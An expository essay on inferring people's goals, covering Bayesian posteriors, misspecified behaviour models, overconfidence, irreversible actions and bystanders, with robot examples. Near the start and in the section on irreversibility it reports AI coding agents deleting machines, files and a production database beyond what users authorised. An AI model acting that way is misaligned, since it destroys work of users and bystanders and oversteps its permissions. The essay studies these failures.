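# Overconfident beliefs about other people's goals, and what a considerate agent destroys when it commits too early

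## Inferring what others want and acting on it

Goal inference is the task of using a person's or another agent's actions to work out what they are trying to achieve. Cars that anticipate lane changes and software assistants that fill gaps in instructions both use some version of it. It matters especially for a *considerate agent*, meaning one whose objective includes the effect of its actions on what other people can achieve. Such an agent usually starts from a guess about what those people want, and it can be nearly certain of that guess even when it is wrong.

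OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user authorised a coding agent, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines and cleared them without asking, killing active processes and force-removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped once the user objected. OpenAI attributes such misbehaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything not clearly prohibited counts as allowed. The company found such behaviour more often than in the previous model, though still at a low rate.

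The episode doesn't show whether the agent assigned a high probability to the machines being disposable or simply acted as if they were. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other, and telling them apart requires some formal tools.

### From a list of goals to a posterior

In a smaller example, a robot tidies a shared pottery studio at closing time, on the manager's instructions. A potter gets up from a half-built clay bowl and walks out by the east door. The robot could drop the bowl into the reclaim bin, where a machine grinds old clay for reuse, but the potter may not have finished with it.

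The robot starts with two *goal hypotheses*, or possible explanations of what the potter is trying to do. Either she has given up on the bowl and is going home, or she is fetching more clay from the storeroom to finish it. Before seeing any behaviour, the robot gives each hypothesis a probability, called its *prior*. Suppose the priors are 30% for going home and 70% for the storeroom.

Next comes the *likelihood*: how probable the robot's model makes the observed behaviour if a given goal were the true one. Suppose a potter on her way home would take the east door with probability 0.88, and a potter on her way to the storeroom with probability 0.27. (These two numbers need not add up to one, since each belongs to a different supposition about her goal.) Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probability of each goal once the behaviour is taken into account:

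$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

For going home, the numerator is 0.88 × 0.30 = 0.264. For the storeroom, it is 0.27 × 0.70 = 0.189. Dividing each by their sum, 0.453, gives 58% for going home and 42% for the storeroom. One glance at a door has nearly doubled the probability that the bowl is scrap. The next update starts from 58%, and several such observations in a row can push the probability very high.

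The division makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one. If the potter has gone outside to take a phone call, her real goal gets no probability, and the two wrong goals share all of it. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring a moving agent's destination, relies on a closed list of goals and describes this as standard in the field. It also reports that when the true goal is missing from the list, its own method gradually becomes less certain, while an earlier method, OWR, commits confidently to a wrong goal.

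The calculation comes from cognitive science and AI planning. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as an account of how people read one another, building on their *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). In their account, an observer has a rough model of how a rational agent plans and uses it to infer goals from actions. In AI planning, Ramírez and Geffner described plan recognition as planning in reverse in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), and used ordinary planning software to work out the likelihoods.

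### The usual model of behaviour

Calculating figures like 0.88 and 0.27 requires an assumption about how people act. The simplest assumption, that people always take the best route to their goal, fails easily. Ramírez and Geffner made it in 2009, and their later paper shows the problem on a small grid with six possible goals. When an agent walks to one of the goals along a path that is not the shortest route to any of them, the 2009 method rules out all six.

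Most systems therefore use a softer rule, the *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with how well it serves the goal:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the cost of reaching goal $g$ from situation $s$ by way of action $a$, so lower-cost actions are more probable. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how reliably people in the model choose actions that serve their goal. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random.

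In the studio, suppose the east door saves two minutes for someone going home and costs an extra minute for someone heading to the storeroom. With $\beta = 1$ per minute, the homegoer prefers the east door by $e^2$, or about 7.4, to 1, which is the 0.88 above. For the storeroom the odds are $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, to 1, which is the 0.27. Changing $\beta$ changes the verdict, although the potter has done exactly the same thing:

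| $\beta$ | P(east door), going home | P(east door), storeroom | Posterior for going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 | 90% |

So $\beta$ also sets how much each action counts as evidence. A designer who sets it too high will read firm intentions into ordinary wandering. (Some robots infer $\beta$ from the behaviour itself.)

No single value of $\beta$ suits everyone. Baker and colleagues point out that a high $\beta$ fits a direct path very well and a meandering one very badly, while a low $\beta$ fits most paths moderately well and none closely. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The model that matched the ratings best had $\beta = 2$, but it also allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. A model that allows neither changes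 of goal nor errands on the way to the final goal can only treat a detour as noise. Suppose the potter took the east door because her locker is beside it, and meant to walk round to the storeroom afterwards. A model that allowed for errands might have kept the storeroom as a likely goal. The robot's model doesn't, so the robot takes the trip to the locker as evidence that she is going home.

A model is *misspecified* when none of its candidates, with its likelihood, matches how the behaviour really arises. The Boltzmann model is misspecified for people in at least one well-documented way, because it treats mistakes as random slips, whereas people often make a bad plan and follow it faithfully. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the model, acknowledges this. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning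 Agents*, demonstrate the effect in a maze of doors, keys and coloured gems. An agent seeking the blue gem picks up one key, then has to turn back for a second. Human observers realised it wanted the blue gem when it turned back. Inference with the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because random noise makes undoing one's own steps fairly probable whatever the goal. A model of agents that plan only a little way ahead matched the human judgements much better on this path (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.80), though the comparison comes from a pilot study of eight people.

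A misspecified model can still identify the right goal. The same paper's short-range planning model was tested on the behaviour of five real people. It surely did not capture their planning exactly, but three-quarters of the way through each episode it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-building puzzle. However, a considerate agent needs to know how probable each goal is, and a model can rank the right goal first while giving it the wrong probability.

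### When a belief is too certain

*Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities assigned to events and how often those events happen. In the standard illustration, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), about 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30% should happen in the long run. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applies the same test to predictions about drivers. When a system gives manoeuvres a probability of 80%, drivers should make them about four times in five.

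A posterior is *overconfident* if the probability it gives to the most likely goal is higher than the rate at which such guesses are right. If the studio robot is 90% sure on a hundred evenings and right on sixty of them, it is overconfident. A single mistake at 90% is only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated robot gets about one in ten such guesses wrong. A calibrated robot is not necessarily useful. If it ignored the potters and always reported the long-run share who go home, it would be calibrated but would have learned nothing about this potter.

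Dawid also proved that a coherent Bayesian, one whose beliefs obey the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. This expectation comes from the agent's own model, so the agent holds it even when the model is wrong. Checking its calibration therefore requires an outside record of what people turned out to want. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which still uses a noisily rational model with a $\beta$ in it, relies on such a record. It fits the goal model beforehand to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets, and adds a separate step to correct the model's confidence on a validation set.

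### Belief, commitment and what cannot be undone

*Commitment* means acting as if one goal hypothesis were certainly true, whatever probability the posterior assigns it. It is a property of the decision rule, but people easily mistake it for overconfidence because both produce the same act.

Suppose clearing the table has a value of 1 to the studio, and grinding up a bowl that the potter still wanted has a value of −50. A robot that weighs both outcomes grinds the bowl only if its probability $p$ that she has gone home satisfies $p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 50$, which means $p$ above about 98%. It therefore leaves the bowl alone at 58%, and also at 90%.

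Each fault can occur by itself. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the potter has gone home, when such guesses are right only 90% of the time, but it only switches off the lamp over her table. She comes back and switches it on again. Or suppose its 58% confidence in the most likely goal is perfectly calibrated, but its decision rule ignores the other goal, so it moves the bowl to a shelf and she has to look for it. An irreversible act can also be entirely appropriate. If the potter has thrown the bowl into the scrap bucket herself, and the robot's 99.9% confidence is calibrated, grinding the clay is what everyone wants.

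Either mental fault can lead the robot to use the grinder at an expected loss. At an overconfident 99%, the robot calculates an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 and goes ahead. At the true rate of 90%, the result is 0.90 − 5, a loss of 4.1. The error comes from the probability, not the decision rule. With the committed rule, the robot grinds even at a calibrated 58%, and the rule itself causes an expected loss of about 20.

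Lasting harm usually requires both an irreversible action and either overconfidence or commitment. But a calibrated robot that is 99.9% sure a bowl is unwanted will still destroy a wanted one about once in a thousand times, a risk it had already considered. A reversible nuisance can also have a permanent consequence, for example if the potter misses the last train while searching the shelves.

Better data and a better behaviour model can fix overconfidence, but they don't help a planner that discards every hypothesis except the top one. *WoRD* points out that a planner with calibrated beliefs can put off committing while the evidence is ambiguous. It still has to be built to do so. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost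 across all the goals it still considers possible.

Whether an action is irreversible often depends on arrangements the agent had no part in. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude, asked by William Baude of the University of Chicago to renumber pages, had deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Baude got the files back because Dropbox had copies. In April an agent working for the company PocketOS had deleted a live database together with its backups. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* (2026) quotes the agent's written account, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would touch only a test environment and had not checked. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence about what produced the act. Taken at face value, though, it describes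 commitment without certainty, and the guess concerned what the command would do, not what anybody wanted. (The security vendor Aembit later noted that the data had been recovered.)

### Users and bystanders

The PocketOS deletion harmed many people who had never dealt with the agent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms. Those customers were *bystanders*, people who are affected by an agent but are not giving it instructions. The potter is also a bystander, while the studio manager is a user.

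Each step above is harder to get right for a bystander than for the user. The evidence is poorer. The 2024 assistant from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues learns from what its user says as well as does, and the user chooses those words to be understood, whereas the potter did not pick a door to inform a robot. The list of hypotheses is also likely to be worse, because designers draw it up with the user's task in mind, and a bystander may want something unrelated to it.

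Mistakes are also harder to correct when the person affected is absent. OpenAI's agent stopped its cleanup because a user was watching and objected, though too late to save some of the work. The potter is out of the room. She may come back to an empty table and blame a colleague, or not know that the studio has a robot, and the robot's records will show no mistake. The robot then lacks the outside check it needs for calibration, because there is no dataset of potters' true intentions to compare its guesses with. An agent that treats the absence of complaints as confirmation will count its unnoticed mistakes as successes.

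Watching bystanders more closely would improve the guesses about what they want, but it also raises the risk of surveillance. *WoRD* warns that its method could be used for behavioural surveillance if applied to passive recordings of movement, and Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues raise the same worry about theirs. A user can accept some observation in return for help, but bystanders are not offered that exchange and may have good reason to refuse it.

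## How weak evidence becomes near-certainty: a worked example

The pottery robot updated its beliefs once, after one glance at a door. Most systems that infer goals keep watching and multiply in a new likelihood for every action. A long run of actions, each compatible with either goal, can then produce near-certainty about the wrong one.

A workshop has two benches, A and B. A colleague is crossing the floor to work at one of them, and a robot could take bench B apart for its timber. She hasn't asked the robot for anything, so she is a bystander. Dismantling B gains 1 if she wants A and loses 1,000 if she wants B. Like the pottery robot, this one weighs both outcomes, so it dismantles B only once the *odds* for A (the probability that she wants A divided by the probability that she wants B) pass 1,000 to 1. This rule is cautious, since it requires a probability above 99.9% that she wants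 A.

The robot's model of her walking is crude but reasonable. If she wants A, each step goes towards A with probability 0.8 and towards B with probability 0.2. If she wants B, the figures are the other way round. A step towards A is therefore four times as probable under goal A as under goal B, and it multiplies the odds for A by 4. A step towards B divides them by 4. With equal priors, after $a$ steps towards A and $b$ steps towards B,

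$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{steps})}{P(B \mid \text{steps})} = 4^{\,a-b}$$

Only the surplus $a-b$ matters, and a surplus of five is enough, because $4^5 = 1{,}024$.

In fact she wants B. A crate blocks the direct path to it, and the way round leads past A, so 60% of her steps go towards A. After 25 steps, the expected counts are 15 towards A and 10 towards B. The odds for A are then 1,024 to 1, and the robot starts on the bench. If it had waited for 40 steps (24 and 16), the odds would have been $4^8$, or 65,536 to 1, and the probability of B about 15 in a million.

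A single step towards A raises the robot's confidence in A only from 50% to 80%. But the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.28 per step, so the odds grow exponentially, and the robot ends up treating a mild, persistent lean in the evidence as proof.

Real steps would not match the expected proportions exactly. If each step independently goes towards A with probability 0.6, a robot that checks after every step passes its threshold within 40 steps in about 83% of runs, and it always does if the walk goes on long enough. If people heading for B moved as the model assumes, the chance of ever reaching a surplus of five steps towards A would be $(0.2/0.8)^5$, or 1 in 1,024, which is the risk the robot calculates it is taking.

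If the robot had known about the crate, it would have concluded that she probably wanted B, not A. Suppose it had known that someone heading for B would take 60% of her steps towards A. Each step towards A would then favour goal A by only 0.8 to 0.6, and each step towards B would favour goal B by 0.4 to 0.2. The same 25 steps would give odds for A of $(4/3)^{15} \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.07, which is about 14 to 1 in favour of B.

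### One step, ten frames

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the observations are independent given the goal. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten frames of a single step towards A, and the software treats each frame as a fresh observation. The odds in favor of A become $4^{10}$ to 1, more than a million to one, when the step justified only 4 to 1.

This error does harm even with no crate and an otherwise perfect model. A robot that counts all its evidence ten times passes its threshold for A as soon as she is one step nearer to A than when she started. When she is walking to B, it wrongly passes that threshold in a quarter of walks, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a robot that counts the evidence once.

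A competent engineer would probably notice the frames, but shared causes are harder to spot. The crate caused every surplus step towards A, so the fifteen steps are closer to one fact about the floor than to fifteen facts about her intentions. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) discusses the same worry in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods calculate the probability of rival family trees from DNA. Interacting positions in a DNA sequence may carry much less information than independent ones, and software that ignores this exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main problem in their field, because non-coding DNA, whose positions should be more independent, produces extreme probabilities more often. Raising the likelihood to the power of one tenth would exactly correct for the ten frames, but nobody knows the right power to correct for the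 crate.

### The least wrong hypothesis wins

More data would not solve the workshop robot's problem. In many familiar settings, a Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis some prior probability eventually finds it, but neither of the robot's two hypotheses about her walking is true, because neither has 60% of the steps going towards A.

Where its belief goes instead depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts what really happens. If behaviour $x$ really occurs with probability $g(x)$, and the hypothesis gives it probability $f(x)$, the divergence is

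$$D(g \,\|\, f) = \sum_x g(x)\,\ln\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the hypothesis gets every probability right and positive otherwise. For hypothesis A it is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.2)$, or about 0.105. For hypothesis B it is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.8)$, or about 0.382. The difference, 0.277, is how much the log-odds for A grow per step on average. Over 25 steps, the average growth is 6.93, the natural logarithm of 1,024.

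With only two hypotheses, the law of large numbers is enough to prove that the one with the smaller divergence from the truth ends up with all the probability. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually puts all its weight on a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is incorrect, and the posterior may then keep shifting among them indefinitely. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for far richer models that the posterior concentrates near whichever hypotheses allowed by the prior have the smallest divergence from the truth.

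These theorems hold only under certain conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) deals mainly with observations that are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and it gives examples in which the obvious requirement on the prior is not enough. People's steps are not independent draws, so the theorems describe an idealised colleague. But a short list of goals avoids most of the technical problems, and the basic mechanism only requires that the evidence keep favouring one goal on average.

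"Least wrong" here means least wrong about her steps. Each of the robot's hypotheses combines a goal with an account of how someone with that goal would walk, and the robot can only test the two together against the data. Hypothesis A fits her steps better than hypothesis B does, even though it is completely wrong about the bench.

### Two goals that fit equally badly

If the detour is milder and her steps split evenly, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.223, so neither fits better. The robot still usually becomes nearly certain of one of them. The odds exceed 1,000 to 1 in one direction or the other about 62% of the time after 100 steps, and 87% of the time after 1,000.

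This happens because the surplus of steps towards A behaves like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Its average is zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the surplus needed for near-certainty stays fixed at five. After 100 steps the typical surplus is about ten. The robot treats this ordinary drift as strong evidence because, under either of its hypotheses, so much drift away from the goal would be very improbable.

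Yang and Zhu call their version of this the fair-coin paradox. A Bayesian compares two hypotheses about a fair coin, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and the other that it lands heads 60% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability falls between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets, and with a million tosses, in fewer than 1%. In the limit, each hypothesis gets a posterior probability of 100% in half of all data sets, although the data contain no information favouring either. Yang and Zhu prove that this happens in general when two hypotheses are equally wrong and make different predictions. They think it helps explain why biologists so often see family trees with probabilities close to 100%, including contradictory trees from the same data under different assumptions.

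Exact ties are rare, and a slight difference in fit ought to settle the matter. Eventually it does. But Yang and Zhu found that the method can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is nearer to the truth and must win in the end. With 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still received more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of data sets. It did so in more than 1% of data sets at every length from 36 tosses to 11,611. (This needs hypotheses on opposite sides of the truth. If both err in the same direction, the better one wins without the drama.)

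The wait is worse than those figures suggest for a robot that can act only once, because the bench is lost as soon as the odds pass the threshold, even if they would have swung back ten steps later. If a share $q$ of her steps goes towards A, with $q$ below one half, the chance that the odds for A ever pass 1,000 to 1 is $(q/(1-q))^5$. The table assumes that she keeps walking indefinitely and that the robot checks after every step.

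| Share of steps towards A | Goal favoured in the long run | Chance that the robot ever dismantles B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as modelled) | B | 0.1% |
| 30% | B | 1.4% |
| 40% | B | 13% |
| 48% | B | 67% |
| 50% | neither | 100% |
| 60% | A | 100% |

At 48%, the convergence theorems imply that a robot that only watched would become certain, correctly, that she wanted B. But a robot with a spanner destroys the bench first in two cases out of three. These numbers assume she walks indefinitely, and a short walk lowers them. At an even split, the chance that the robot acts within 100 steps is about 62%.

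Yang and Zhu grant that it may be legitimate to blame the paradox on the user, who left out the true hypothesis, but they object that an inference method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. Adding the missing hypothesis fixes the problem when somebody can name it. Suppose the robot also considered that she might be wandering with no preference between the benches. After 100 evenly split steps, the evidence would favour wandering over either goal by about five billion to one.

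### A goal that starts at zero

A goal left off the list, like the potter's phone call, in effect has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. If a designer sets bench B's prior to zero, believing that nobody uses it any more, the colleague can take a thousand steps straight towards it and the robot will still be certain that she wants A.

A tiny prior is very different. If B starts at one in a million, ten steps in a row towards it bring the odds back to about even, since $4^{10}$ is just over a million. (The robot's threshold would already have been passed before she moved, so a narrow prior can do its damage without any evidence at all.)

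The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule against such zeros in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). He suggested that when a quantity can take only a limited number of values, none of them should get probability zero. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). Lindley made an exception for logic, since a calculation can establish a digit of pi for certain.

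Lindley's own example shows how easily people can assign zero probability to a possibility without noticing. A scientist models a sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a probability of a half of being a one. A second scientist lets the coin have an unknown bias, and so can learn from the run of zeros. But if the digits alternate, this scientist also keeps giving the next digit a probability of about a half of being a one. A model in which each digit depends on the previous digit can learn that pattern, but fails on a repeating group of three. Each model implicitly gives zero probability to patterns that the next model allows. Lindley accepted that people must still work with simplified models, but advised them to be ready to abandon a model when the data look strange.

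The workshop robot has this hidden kind of zero. It obeyed Cromwell's rule for the benches, with a prior of 50% on each, but gave no probability to "she wants B and something is in her way". If it had set aside 1% of B's prior (0.5% of the total probability) for that case, and used the 60% figure for her steps, the expected counts would have raised the odds for A to about 16 to 1 after 15 steps. The odds would then have fallen to 7 to 1 after 25 steps, and after 50 the robot would have favoured B. It would never have come near its threshold, and the bench would have been saved.

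Finding the right place is difficult because a designer can't list every obstacle or goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, try to move that work from the designer to a language model. They study *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm by joystick and the arm helps with whatever it infers the person is doing. The standard approach lists the possible goals once, at the start, and then only updates how likely each one is. In their system, a language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can join the list after the person opens the oven. If the person's movements match none of the listed goals, the arm hands back full control.

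In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering by hand with the system than with existing methods. Users keep a hand on the joystick throughout. A goal that the language model hasn't yet proposed has probability zero, but that probability can rise later.

### After a change of mind

So far her choice of bench has stayed the same. Suppose instead that there is no crate, the robot's model of her steps is exactly right, and she wants bench A at first. After 20 steps she changes her mind and heads for B.

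By then the expected counts are 16 steps towards A and 4 towards B. The surplus of 12 gives odds of $4^{12}$, or nearly 17 million to one, which the evidence so far justifies. Her new steps reduce the surplus by 0.6 each on average, so the odds take about 20 more steps to return to even. For the first 13 or so, the robot is still confident enough to take her new bench apart. The delay grows with the number of steps she spent pursuing A, so after 200 steps the robot would need about 200 more to return to even odds.

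The robot's model is misspecified because it assumes that goals don't change, and a small correction helps a lot. If the robot instead assumes a 1% chance, before each step, that she has switched goals, its probability for B can't be below 1% when it sees the step. The odds for A therefore can't exceed 99 to 1 before the step or 396 to 1 after it, so her steps alone will never bring them to 1,000 to 1. From the highest level the robot can sustain, three consecutive steps towards B bring the odds back to about even.

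Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) report in *I've Changed My Mind* that most work on robots inferring human goals leaves out that correction and assumes the goal stays fixed throughout the collaboration. They tested the consequences in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, where a cook starts one dish and may switch to another, giving 870 possible pairs of first and second dish. Two methods designed for fixed goals did well when the cook never switched but struggled when the cook did.

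Ghose and colleagues' main comparison, though, was with a Bayesian method that already allows for switches, and their approach beat that too. Switches are hard to track because recipes overlap. Fetching berries is useful for both a smoothie and a parfait, so when the goal changes, some past actions remain relevant and others become misleading. Their robot keeps several candidate subsets of the cook's past actions and looks for one that fits a single recipe. In a demonstration on a physical robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The Bayesian method correctly identified the smoothie but then had trouble updating until the final step. This was a single staged run, but it suggests that allowing for a switch may not be enough when the evidence for the old goal still looks relevant.

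### What she could have done instead

An action is evidence about a goal only in comparison with the actions the person passed over. In the Boltzmann model of behaviour, the denominator of the likelihood is a sum over everything the person might have done, so any error in that list distorts the likelihood. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this error. It opens with a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

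They then ran simulations on small grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred from it how much the person minded lava and taking a long time. The researchers deliberately gave the robot a wrong idea of the available routes and measured its *regret*, here the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

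The mistake often did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error Freedman and colleagues tried. When both the real and the assumed list contained the best route, a list that was too short tended to make the robot overconfident, and one that was too long tended to make it underconfident. These two errors had exactly equal and opposite effects. They prove that this happens whenever the person would demonstrate the same route from either list. Swapping the real list with the assumed one then turns every loss into an equal gain, so if each arrangement is as likely as its swap, the expected regret is zero.

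The serious harm came when the two lists overlapped only partly and the best route was only on the robot's list. Mean regret was then 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. When the robot's list contained all the person's real options plus a better one that the person lacked, the mean was 0.23 and the worst case 1.6. In one of the bad cases, the person wanted a short route with little lava, but had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

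Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The advice would not have saved bench B, where the robot's mistake was to assume an option that the colleague didn't have, the direct path through the crate. Assuming extra options is fairly safe if the person's best option is really open to them, but much less so if something has blocked it. An extra option also did harm in their example of a human bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also imagined a route that avoided the lava and never arrived. The extra route left the robot less confident than it should have been, and it still acted worse, with a regret of 0.67.

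### Ordinary walking read as a message

A robot can also be wrong about why a person is acting. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may exaggerate their actions to make the goal obvious. A robot that expects this will draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour, and those conclusions will be too strong if the person was just doing the task.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal, and a robot literal if it assumes the person is doing that. A *pedagogic* person acts to teach a literal robot what the goal is, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. In their example, walking on pavement is always allowed, and the robot has to learn whether walking on grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass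 to show that it is allowed.

Now the robot sees somebody walk on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot assigns a probability of two-thirds to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot becomes certain of it, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was in fact literal, the evidence supports only the two-thirds probability.

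The opposite mismatch, a literal robot watching a pedagogic person, makes the robot's inference too weak. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the safer mistake, in any situation where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write $V_{pl}$ for the payoff when a pedagogic person is paired with a literal robot, and label the other pairings in the same way, with the person's letter first. Then

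$$V_{pp} \ge V_{pl} \ge V_{ll} \ge V_{lp}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person teaches in order to help the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person can never do worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

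The proof assumes that people teach at least competently and that robots model them accurately. Milli and Dragan therefore checked the ranking on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. In one condition, people were asked only to score points. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch and earn them a bonus. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only scoring points, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The literal model fit 30% of these would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explains only part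 of the gap.

Making the robot's model of people more accurate does not guarantee better inferences about their goals. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with two goals and three actions in which one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as a rival model does, yet gives the true goals a lower posterior probability. A model can gain most of its predictive success on actions that only one goal would produce, where inference is easy anyway. For ambiguous actions, inference depends on the ratio of the action's probability under one goal to its probability under the other, and the better predictor may be worse at estimating that ratio.

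Suppose the robot in the workshop reads its colleague's steps as pedagogic. It assumes that a colleague who wanted B would avoid stepping towards A, so as not to mislead anyone, and it changes its figures from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.95 and 0.05. Each surplus step now multiplies the odds by 19, so a surplus of three is enough to pass 1,000 to 1. The average time until the bench comes apart falls from 25 steps to 15.

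*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues for the other side. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two block shapes together. At one point, the only good move for the first shape is to place a block at the side, while the second shape allows either a side block or a top block. For a literal robot, a side block can at most double the odds of the first shape. If the robot began with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second shape, doubling isn't enough, so when the person wants the first shape, the robot will build the wrong one whatever the person does. A robot that reads moves as signals, which the paper calls *pragmatic*, assumes that anyone wanting the second shape would have placed a top block because that indicates it more clearly, so it takes the side block as a request for the first shape and builds that.

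So literal inference can also lock in a mistake, here by giving an action too little weight instead of too much. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, however accurate the robot's model of them is. That seems right for a user who knows the robot is watching and wants to correct it, because a more responsive robot is easier to correct. But the colleague in the workshop isn't trying to steer the robot and doesn't know that it treats her steps as instructions, so a more responsive robot would respond to the crate sooner.

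## A considerate agent and the only key

The workshop robot caused damage by taking a bench apart. An agent can do as much harm by taking away something that somebody else needs. Designing the agent to be considerate won't prevent this if it is nearly certain that nobody needs the thing.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to build a considerate agent with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such an agent has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out. The proposal adds a reward that depends on how well others could do in the state the agent leaves behind. The published version (2022) illustrates the idea with a shared student kitchen, where the agent has to cook without spoiling things for the next cook, who is a bystander.

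### Scoring the state left behind

The agent represents what others want with *value functions*. A value function $V$ gives, for each state of the world, the total reward someone can expect from then on. It depends on their abilities and habits as well as their goal. A tall cook and a short cook may both want the salt, but putting it on a high shelf is worse for the short one. Each value function serves as a goal hypothesis, and the agent has a finite list of them with a probability $P(V)$ for each.

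The agent's reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ then becomes

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s' \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward, and $F$ scores the final state from the others' point of view. (The general formula also allows for discounting later rewards, but none of the experiments do this.) Alamdari and colleagues call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ *caring coefficients*. In their experiments $\alpha_1$ is always 1, so the agent's consideration for others depends only on $\alpha_2$, and the agent is selfish when $\alpha_2$ is 0.

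They offer three ways to calculate $F$ and compare them in a small world where six agents, each with its own door, take turns playing with a doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave the doll for the others.

| Rule | Score $F(s')$ | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
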